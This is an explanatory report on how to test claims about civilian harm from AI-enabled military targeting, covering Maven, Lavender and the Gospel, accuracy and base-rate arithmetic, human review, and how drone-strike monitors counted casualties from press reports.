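# Checking civilian harm from AI-enabled targeting when governments hold the data

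## Who claims what about AI targeting, and who holds the records

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine learning to detect, identify, rank or recommend targets for attack, whether or not a person approves each strike. Most of it uses decision support systems, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a commander in between. The United States relied heavily on decision support software in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, and Israel has used similar systems in Gaza. Military officials say the software makes strikes faster and better informed. Some of its advocates add that it will spare civilians, while critics expect it to harm more of them.

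Part of this disagreement is about facts, which are hard to establish because the militaries whose claims are in question hold most of the relevant records. Definitions of civilian harm also vary. The narrowest covers only the death or injury of civilians, while wider ones include damage to homes, water supplies and hospitals, so a figure means little unless its author states which definition was used.

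### From sensor data to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out the official US sequence in their doctrine on joint targeting. Planned attacks follow a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of results. Targets that appear at short notice go through a quicker series of steps (find, fix, track, target, engage), also followed by an assessment, but the work is much the same in both cases.

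Drones, satellites, radars and listening posts supply raw data. An analyst, or a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures, picks something out of it, such as a vehicle, a launcher or a figure entering a house. This detection is only a claim that an object of some type is at some place. Other intelligence has to establish whose it is and what it is for. If staff think the object worth attacking, they nominate it. According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, they then vet it (check the intelligence), validate it (check that an attack would comply with the law and the commander's guidance), and list and prioritise it (rank it among other targets). Planners compare the site with the No Strike List, a global register of protected civilian facilities, estimate the civilian harm to expect, and choose an aircraft and a weapon. A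 commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the attack. Afterwards, analysts study new imagery to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

Software can now take part in nearly every stage of a strike except the approval. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. With three mouse clicks, he turned an object on the screen into a detection. He then moved the detection into a workflow, compared proposed courses of action, including which asset should carry out the attack, and sent the chosen one forward, all in a single program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after a strike the system can review the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes.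 An outsider who hears that a strike "used AI" therefore learns little, because the phrase covers both a model that labelled a truck in old drone footage and one that put a particular house at the top of the day's list.

### Maven

The program Stanley was showing grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects and people of interest in surveillance footage that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines these detections with radar signals, intercepted communications, troop records and supply data on one map. According to Klare, Anthropic's large language model Claude was added in late 2024, and commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use and turned to other suppliers. Just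 Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) discusses a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which Stanley stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Maven has grown quickly. The Pentagon's first contract for the platform, in May 2024, was worth $480 million, and a year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a "program of record", with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told Tech Policy Press' *Project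 Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses it.

Maven's largest test was the Iran campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts that at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Over 38 days the total reached 13,000. Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus credits it with supporting almost all of 13,500 strikes, whereas Harper reports Stanley as saying that it helped. A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that Stanley's video had led people to conclude, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war.

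### The case for and the case against

The official case for AI targeting puts speed first. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a statement replayed in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that AI can do in seconds work that takes hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps made Maven into a working tool. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports from the study that the eventual goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Newcastle University (2026) cites Georgetown research on the same corps as showing that a team of 2,000 people was cut to 20.

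Supporters of AI targeting also argue that it gives militaries better information. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, says that in the counterterrorism years his command left much of what it collected unexamined because it had too few analysts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool, demonstrated by Palantir engineers, that searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Because the No Strike List can be out of date, the engineers want to add phone-location data, social media posts and aid workers' reports, which no human staff could read in time. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, accepts that AI could help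 militaries improve their record.

The mechanism is plausible. But the figures officials have offered from Iran are counts of targets, munitions, users and days, which measure output. Testing the claim about civilians requires a harm rate, the share of strikes that kill or injure at least one civilian. Even if that rate fell, more people could die. If software halved the harm rate but led to ten times as many strikes, five times as many strikes would harm civilians.

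One critic, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI, told Democracy Now! that a military targeting system is a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. In a hypothetical chain of three steps, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the final output would be right about 73% of the time. Real systems can do better, since a second source may correct the first and a person may catch the mistake. The critics' argument therefore depends on how well that person checks the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and in Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September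 made a similar point. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that laboratory tests reveal little about how people use such tools under time pressure and inside a chain of command, so these tests will not settle the matter.

The critics, too, argue mostly from how the systems work. They can seldom show that a particular software error caused a particular death, and in the most notorious case, the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, AI's role remains unclear. Both sides agree that a human approves the strikes. They disagree about how effective a check that approval is, which one could measure with records of how long each reviewer spent on a recommendation and how often reviewers rejected one.

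### Who has the evidence

Those records, if they exist, are on military networks. The main kinds of evidence divide as follows.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike log | Military | Time, place and weapon for each strike | Who was in the building |
| Strike video | Military | The scene from above, before and after impact | People under roofs or rubble; later deaths in hospital |
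| Intelligence files | Military | Why analysts thought the target lawful | Whether they were right |
| Software logs | Military, with contractors running the system | What the software flagged, who approved it and how fast | Anything the system did not save |
| Witnesses and relatives | Outsiders | Names, ages, occupations, who was present | The intended target |
| Hospital and burial records | Local institutions | Deaths, injuries and dates | Often, which strike caused them |
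| Photographs, video, commercial satellite images | Public | Location, damage, sometimes the time | The intelligence behind the attack |
| Weapon debris | People at the site | The type of munition | Who chose the target, and why |

The military can miss civilian deaths partly because an overhead camera shows a roof, and few investigators visit the ruins in hostile territory. A strike log also records what the attackers believed, so if analysts mistook a family for a group of fighters, the log will show a successful attack on fighters. Nobody reading it has a reason to look again unless somebody who knew the dead reports the mistake.

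Outsiders have the opposite problem. Neighbours can name the people killed in a house but may not know that an armed group kept a radio in the cellar, or may know and prefer not to say. When two air forces bomb the same country, as the American and Israeli ones did in Iran, debris may be the only evidence of which one dropped a bomb, and it is weak evidence if both buy from the same manufacturer. Outsiders also hear mainly about strikes that hurt somebody, because an attack on an empty depot leaves little public trace. They can often count the harmful strikes but not the total number of strikes, so they can't calculate a harm rate.

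When targeting uses software, the contractor also holds records. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform containing data that the Defense Department owns. Palantir referred DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. It has since become harder to find out whom to ask. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, now lists two officials on its website, and that in November spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

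Governments may not hold all the records needed to check whether AI played a part in a strike. Airwars, an independent monitor (an organisation outside the warring parties that records strikes and casualties), asked the US military whether AI had assisted a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing". If that is true, some of the evidence was never kept in a usable form.

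### Civilians, combatants and people in between

Two honest investigators with access to every record might still report different numbers of civilian dead because they classified the same dead differently. In a war between states, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical and religious staff. The enemy may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight through wounds or capture. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as everyone else, and attackers may not target them. But a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses that protection while doing so. For example, a farmer who lays a roadside bomb is a lawful target while he lays it, but he remains a civilian throughout.

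What counts as direct participation in hostilities is contested. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts an act as direct participation if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or protected people and property, would cause that harm directly, and is done in support of one side against another. Driving ammunition to a firing position meets this test, but cooking for fighters does not. Members of armed groups are harder to classify because they wear no uniform and have no formal combatant status. The Red Cross would allow attacks at any time only on members whose continuing job is to fight, while the United States takes the broader view that belonging to the group can be enough.

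The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person of uncertain status as a civilian. The United States never ratified it, and in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine holds that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. However, a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual told commanders to presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An unidentified man in his twenties killed beside a known militant may therefore be recorded as a civilian in one count and a fighter in another. The labels used in targeting software involve the same choice. Israel's Lavender system, which generated lists of people to attack, at one point held 37,000 names. Most were suspected junior militants who, Vision of Humanity reports, fitted the category of "military-aged male", which is based on age and sex and has no standing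 in the law.

### The drone war as precedent

Starting in 2002, the United States used armed drones to kill suspected militants in Yemen, Pakistan, Somalia and elsewhere. Officials called the strikes precise and kept the logs and video secret, while monitors compiled competing casualty counts from local reports. Few other cases have such a long record of official claims and outside evidence, along with later disclosures that can be used to check both. The drone campaign is therefore the best available guide to the current dispute over AI targeting, although three things have changed.

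The most obvious difference is scale. US drones carried out roughly 400 strikes in Pakistan over fourteen years, few enough for a monitor to open a file on each. In Iran, US forces hit more than twice that number of targets in a day. The air war against Islamic State, with more than 30,000 coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria, falls between the two and is in some ways a closer comparison to Iran than Pakistan is.

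Targeting decisions have also sped up. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait over 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He criticized the delay and blamed it on restrictions commanders had imposed. But weeks of deliberation leave documents and people who remember the discussions. DefenseScoop describes Maven as cutting the time from sensor to shooter from hours to minutes or less.

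Finally, more layers of software separate the sensor from the decision. An investigator who wanted to know why a drone crew fired could, in principle, ask the crew and the analysts who had watched the same video. But a pilot who attacks a target from a Maven list may not know which model first flagged it, or what data the model had.

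## Turning an accuracy claim into a number that can be tested

An official who calls AI-enabled targeting accurate may be talking about the weapon, the software, the person on the list, the strike or the whole campaign. Each meaning requires a different formula and different data.

| What "accurate" means | Formula | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its aim point | Weapons landing within a set distance of the aim point ÷ weapons released | Aim points and impact points | The military has both; outsiders can locate many impacts from craters |
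| The software labels an object correctly | Correct labels ÷ all labels, or objects found ÷ objects present | Test images whose contents are known | The military and its contractors |
| The person flagged is a combatant | Combatants flagged ÷ everyone flagged | The list, and separate evidence of what each person did | The military has the list; relatives and neighbours have much of the evidence |
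| The strike harms no civilian | 1 − (strikes that killed or injured a civilian ÷ all strikes) | A full strike log and an inquiry at each site | The military has the log; outsiders often know more about the sites |
| The campaign's toll is low | Civilians killed, as a total or as a share of all deaths | A count of the dead and the status of each | Health authorities, independent monitors and, for fighters, the military |

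A high score on one row does not guarantee a high score on the next. A March 2026 article in Air Force Times reports that the Tomahawk missile that hit the girls' school in Minab killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian figures. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge of the strike but thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates its operators gave it. If he is right, the strike was accurate in the first sense even though it was catastrophic in the fourth.

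Claims about guided weapons belong to the first row. Engineers usually state this kind of accuracy as the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. When the IDF, the Israeli military, answered press questions about its AI systems in 2024, it also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. That claim helps show whether a bomb will hit the intended house, but not whether the right person lives there or who else is at home.

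The last two rows can also diverge, because a harm rate counts the strikes that harmed civilians, not the number of people harmed. The US-led coalition against Islamic State reported civilian deaths in one strike in 157, but that rate doesn't show how many people died in each. For Gaza, the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that civilians made up 83% of the people Israeli forces had killed by May 2025. The essay attributes only part of this to AI, since the total also depends on weapons, tactics and how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. A campaign's toll can discredit the claim that its strikes spared civilians, but it can't show how accurate an algorithm was.

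### Why a 95% accurate system can be wrong about most of its targets

Percentages are easiest to misread in the third row. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are militants. It flags 90% of the militants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
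| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The system correctly classifies 94,950 people, or 95% of those it screens. But only 900 of the 5,850 people it flags are militants, and the other 4,950 are flagged wrongly. The share of flagged people who are militants is the system's positive predictive value, which here is about 15%.

The cause is the base rate, the proportion of militants in the population. With 99 other people for every militant, a 5% error rate among the others produces far more names than a 90% success rate among the militants. If *p* is the base rate, then:

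Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If the same software screens a group in which one person in ten is a militant, its positive predictive value rises to 67%. To reach 90% in the original population while still catching 900 militants, the software could wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 non-militants, which requires a specificity of 99.9%. Overall accuracy doesn't measure any of this, because a program that cleared everyone in the original population would be right 99% of the time without finding any militants.

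So an auditor who is told a system is "95% accurate" also needs to know the base rate. That is a problem because the military has to estimate the number of militants from intelligence, possibly the same intelligence that feeds the system.

### What the Maven figures measure

The best-known published test results for Maven concern objects, not people. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

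"Correctly identified" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 vehicles that were there, or that 60 of every 100 labels it applied were right. The difference matters because a false label can get civilians killed, while a missed launcher mostly means the military loses a target. Interpreting the comparison with analysts also requires knowing how many images the testers used, which types of object they included, who decided the right answers, and whether the analysts and the software had the same images and the same amount of time.

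These figures are also too old to describe the software that US forces used in Iran in 2026. Newer official statements are more favourable but less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the programme's achievements improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no score. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, acknowledged that everyone wants a report card, but the number he gave was an 80% improvement in latency, or processing delay, in a year.

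Faster processing is useful, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports an experiment in which algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, though some of the plans were wrong.

Two reviews of Katrina Manson's book on Maven give figures for the software's errors. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were incorrect. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review, gives a later figure from Ukraine, where Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment. This rate illustrates the base-rate problem. Across a search area of 100 square kilometres, it would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real targets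 and the software found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be right.

The Economist's review also describes a case that favours the software. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A tool that did this reliably could save lives. But the video was already known to contain a shepherd, so the test could not show how often Maven misses such people or reports people who are not there. Frequent false warnings may lead operators to start ignoring real ones.

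### From the test range to a new theatre

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) quotes an account of the first time American soldiers hit a target that an AI program had located and identified. The target was a tank on a training range at Fort Liberty. The test proved that the links from sensor to software to rocket launcher worked, which had been in doubt, but it could not show how the software would perform where an enemy hides its tanks and farmers drive tractors.

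A computer-vision model learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects in its training pictures, including patterns in the background. According to The Economist's review, models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the Americans then gathered more satellite images and asked their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the results improved.

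Retraining can also produce misleading accuracy scores when a team picks the best of many models. The Economist's review reports that in 2021–22 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. When a team tries that many models on one set of images, some will score well partly by luck. The selected models need a second test on images that weren't used to choose them, and the score from that test is the one to quote.

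The confidence scores that many models attach to each detection can also be wrong. In a well-calibrated model, 90 of every 100 detections made with 90% confidence are correct. A Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental Air Force program that did not meet this standard in 2021. Developers had trained it to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, so an operator who trusted the score would have had no warning that most detections were wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

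A change of theatre can make a targeting system more or less accurate. Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front because the rest are camouflaged, but that it suits large offensives against targets in the open. Many of Iran's military installations were fixed and visible, so Maven's detections there may have been better than its record in Ukraine suggests. But recognising a building from above is easier than knowing who uses it now, as Minab showed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A test result therefore needs to include the place, season and date.

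### Lavender and the Gospel

The public claims about Israel's two best-known AI targeting systems are of different kinds. The Gospel identifies buildings and structures that fighters may be using, and Lavender identifies people. The claim about the Gospel concerns results. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that the military credited the Gospel with identifying enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven. Testing the claimed reduction would require comparing civilian harm rates for strikes the Gospel proposed with rates for strikes analysts proposed without it, on similar targets in similarly crowded places.

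Lavender has a published error rate, although it comes from anonymous officers and the Israeli military has not endorsed it. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the army knew that the system, which marked as many as 37,000 people, made "errors" in about 10% of cases. According to the article, the figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

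The staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already flagged, so the 90% is a positive predictive value, and the base-rate calculation does not reduce it further. If the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. A random check of several hundred names can reasonably estimate such a rate to within a few percentage points.

The larger uncertainty is what counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, and even an armed group's members may not all be fighters in the Red Cross's sense. If the checkers accepted a looser link than the law requires, the share of people who were lawful targets was below 90%. The checkers also worked for the army and presumably relied on its intelligence, so if a phone had changed hands and the files still listed the old owner, they could have repeated the machine's mistake.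 Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The sample also reflects the cut-off in use when it was drawn. Systems that rank people usually give each person a score, and staff choose the cut-off for inclusion on the list. Lowering it adds weaker candidates, so an accuracy rate measured at one cut-off does not hold at another.

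Even a list without errors would not have protected the people around each target. Abraham's sources said the army systematically attacked these men in their homes, usually at night with their families present, and used another program, Where's Daddy?, to learn when they had arrived. A strike could therefore kill a correctly identified fighter's children and still count as accurate on the third row of the table. The figure of 37,000 also does not measure how many people on the list the army attacked.

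The IDF rejected this account in a statement that The Washington Times (2024) reported on 3 April, the day Abraham's investigation appeared. The IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described what the journalists had asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and its procedures call for a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The statement contains no error rate.

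The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of human review may both be true, since the military was citing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The rules could require an independent check of each target even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on it, as one said he normally did. Even if Lavender is a database, its error rate still matters, because a database can list the wrong people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims about Lavender without access to the systems.

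### What human approval adds

Officials often answer doubts about the software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. How much the person's review helps depends on what information that person has that the software lacks. In the worked example, a reviewer who approves all 5,850 names leaves the positive predictive value at 15%. According to Abraham's source, the 20-second check was mainly to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was male. If one in ten of the 4,950 people wrongly flagged were a woman and all the militants were men, the check would remove 495 names and raise the positive predictive value to only about 17%.

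A separate source of evidence would help far more. If a second check caught 90% of militants and cleared 95% of others, and its errors were independent of the first system's, about 810 militants and 250 other people would remain on the list. The positive predictive value would rise to about 77%, but the check would wrongly remove another 90 militants. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources before he trusts an identification, and this calculation supports that practice. But it works only if the sources fail independently. A reviewer who had checked the Minab coordinates against the same outdated records would have confirmed them.

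Reviewers also need time. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each target would get just under three minutes. Real headquarters may assign more staff or send only some targets for full review, but unless the number of reviewers grows with the output, the time per target shrinks. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is already eroding. Kraus's review of Manson's book cites an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

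A high acceptance rate may mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewer has stopped checking. One way to tell is to insert some targets known to be false and count how many the reviewer rejects. The results will probably vary with the task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that people can second-guess AI when its use is narrow enough for them to have a good sense of what the answer should look like. An experienced imagery analyst may have that sense about a picture of a tank, but anyone would probably struggle to have it about a score that software has computed from a stranger's phone records.

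### Questions to put to an accuracy claim

An auditor who meets a new percentage can begin with these questions:

- Does it count weapons, labels, people, strikes or deaths, and what is the denominator? "60% accurate" is untestable until someone says 60% of what.
- Who decided which answers were correct, and did they have evidence that the system had not already used?
- How did the testers choose their sample, how large was it, and what did they do with the cases they could not resolve? Dropping the doubtful ones usually raises the score.
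- Where and when did the test take place, and has anyone changed the model, the data or the cut-off since?
- How many false alarms did the system raise, and how common are real targets in the population or area it searches?
- What did the human reviewers see, how long did they spend, and how often did they say no?
- If the claim is that AI reduces civilian harm, what was the harm rate for comparable strikes without it, and did investigators look for casualties equally hard in both groups?

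## Counting deaths from public reports, as the drone strike monitors did

Calculating a harm rate requires a count of the strikes that harmed civilians. The US government published no such count for most of its drone campaign in Pakistan, so independent monitors made their own from news reports. Three shaped the public debate: New America, a Washington think tank then called the New America Foundation; the Long War Journal, a project of another Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies; and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. All three practised casualty recording, which means documenting deaths incident by incident, with sources, instead of estimating a total statistically. They read many of the same articles, yet in late 2012 their figures for civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2011 ranged from 3 to 157.

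### What the press reports contained

*Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah, 2012), a study for Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic, found that news articles about a strike often gave only the location, the apparent target, the number of dead and an official's claim that they were militants. International news organisations could rarely enter the tribal areas, so they relied on local freelancers, who often could not reach the site either and instead telephoned a few officials. An international outlet would usually leave out civilian deaths if one freelancer found signs of them and three or four others did not. Researchers at New York University examined the articles behind New America's data for January to July 2012 and found that 74% relied solely on anonymous officials for the number of militants killed.

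Ten articles about a strike might all repeat one official's statement. Villagers were not always better witnesses, since some feared the militants who lived among them, and militants sometimes removed the bodies before anyone else could identify them. Bill Roggio, who runs the Long War Journal's count, calls his own figures estimates in *Pakistan Strikes*, citing the Taliban's control of the area and the shortage of reporters there.

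### From reports to a record

Monitors first had to learn that a strike had taken place. New America searched a fixed list of outlets: three international news agencies, the leading Pakistani newspapers, and some large Western, South Asian and Middle Eastern broadcasters and papers. The Long War Journal used Pakistani papers, the agencies and its own reporting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched more widely than either, and its *Our methodology* lists sources that include some reports in Urdu, leaked government documents, court filings and three of its own field investigations. Even so, a strike in a remote area could go unreported at first. Nobody reported the attack of 26 October 2011, which killed at least 13 people, until two days later, after the wounded had reached a hospital in Mir Ali. New America did not list it until the Columbia researchers pointed it out.

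Next, the monitor has to decide which reports describe the same event. The Bureau counted missiles as separate strikes if they landed more than an hour apart or more than a couple of miles apart. Without such a rule, a monitor can count one attack twice because two articles name different villages, or count two attacks as one. On 1 January 2011 the United States reportedly carried out four strikes in North Waziristan, and Airwars notes that some outlets confused the third with the fourth. New America counted two strikes on 11 July 2011 as one. Reports described at least five deaths in one strike and at least ten in the other, but New America gave a minimum of seven for the two together, a figure it took from a BBC article about only one of them.

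The Bureau gave events with only a single report a code with the suffix "C" and left them out of its totals. The Pakistani newspaper The News reported that one such event, an attack on 22 August 2011, killed an Arab family, including two children. Grut and Shah thought the exclusion sensible but pointed out that a family may have died without being included in anyone's count.

Attribution was fairly easy in Pakistan, where few aircraft other than the CIA's drones carried out strikes. It was much harder in Yemen, where American, Yemeni, Saudi and Emirati aircraft all carried out airstrikes and journalists tended to call any airstrike a drone strike. The Bureau listed a strike in Yemen as a confirmed US drone attack if an American source or a named senior Yemeni source acknowledged it, or if three different types of local source, such as officials, tribesmen and eyewitnesses, all described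 a drone. It listed the rest as possible. In Somalia, it investigated a series of US drone strikes that Iran's Press TV had reported, concluded that the reports were not credible, and excluded them.

The Bureau and New America then published a minimum and a maximum for each strike, while the Long War Journal chose one number. Roggio told the Columbia researchers that when China's Xinhua agency reported 11 dead in a strike and Agence France-Presse reported 12, he used 12 because the French report was later and he trusted it more. A single number is easier to quote, but it hides the disagreement between reports that a range would show. However, adding the ranges for hundreds of strikes produces a very wide total range, since the overall minimum assumes that the lowest report was right every time.

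Classifying the dead caused the largest differences. The monitors' rules, which Singh (2013), in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties*, set side by side for the legal website Lawfare, were these:

| | New America | Long War Journal | The Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Militant, civilian, unknown | Militant, civilian | Civilian, child and total; no militant tally |
| Figure given | Range | Single number | Range |
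| Test for a civilian | Two or more outlets say "civilians", "women" or "children" | No published test | Credible report, with conflicts shown in the range |
| One outlet reports civilians and the others do not | Unknown | Editor's judgement | 0 to X |

Under its two-outlet rule, New America counted the dead as militants if two reports said "militants", even if others said "people". If an article mentioned "some" civilians without a number and no other source gave one, New America put a third of that article's dead in the civilian or unknown column. Singh noted that anyone could apply these rules to the same articles and get the same answer, which is an advantage. The two-outlet rule also kept out lone false reports. But it treated each outlet as an independent source. Several agencies might quote the same officials while only one newspaper found a relative, so "militants" met the rule's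 requirement far more easily than "civilians".

The Bureau expressed the same uncertainty as a range, using its 0-to-X rule. When only one source reported civilian deaths, or when other sources contradicted the report, the Bureau set the minimum at zero and the maximum at X, the highest number reported. After a strike on 27 June 2011, most outlets said the dead were militants, but a villager, Hajji Malak Dildar, told the Afghan agency Pajhwok that 20 civilians had died. The Bureau's entry, preserved in Airwars' *Pakistan*, lists 12 to 21 total deaths and 0 to 20 civilian deaths. Grut and Shah listed this strike among those for which New America included the reported civilian deaths in neither its "civilian" column nor its "unknown" column.

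A 0-to-X entry preserves the villager's claim for later investigators without asserting that it is true. But the maximum may include many false claims, and the minimum may leave out true ones. The Bureau used only the minimum in its own charts.

Finally, the monitor has to revise its counts. Tolls rise when wounded people die and fall when rescuers correct an early guess, so the Bureau replaced old figures with later ones from the same source. Evidence can also arrive years later. In January 2014 the Bureau published a secret Pakistani government record of the strikes, which listed two deaths from an attack on 16 August 2011. The press had reported up to seven. The Bureau's entry now gives 2 to 7 deaths in total but 3 to 4 civilian deaths, so the minimum for civilians is higher than the minimum for everyone killed. Such inconsistencies can arise when a monitor adds a new source to an old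 file.

### One strike in three records

Around noon on 30 October 2011, missiles hit a vehicle near Datta Khel in North Waziristan and damaged a house. The next morning, The Express Tribune's *Drone strike kills six in N Waziristan* (2011) reported six people dead and two injured. Long War Journal (2011), relying on Xinhua and Agence France-Presse, recorded six "militants" killed and repeated Xinhua's report that armed Taliban had taken the bodies away. That could mean that the dead were Taliban, or only that the Taliban controlled the district.

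By Monday, The News was now reporting that four of the dead worked at a local chromite mine, and it named one of them as Saeedur Rahman, a dealer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Four civilians reported killed in latest CIA drone strike* (2011) included this account the same day. In March 2012 the New York Times named three more men, Khastar Gul, Mamrud Khan and Noorzal Khan, after speaking to their relative, a 64-year-old farmer.

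A year after the strike, the monitors' records still disagreed. A Bureau article republished as MintPress News' *Counting The Bodies In The Pakistani Drone Campaign* compares them:

| | Sources cited | Deaths | Status of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal | 2 | 6 | Militants |
| New America | 6 | 3–6 | Unknown |
| The Bureau | 12 | 4–6 | 4 civilians, the rest alleged militants |

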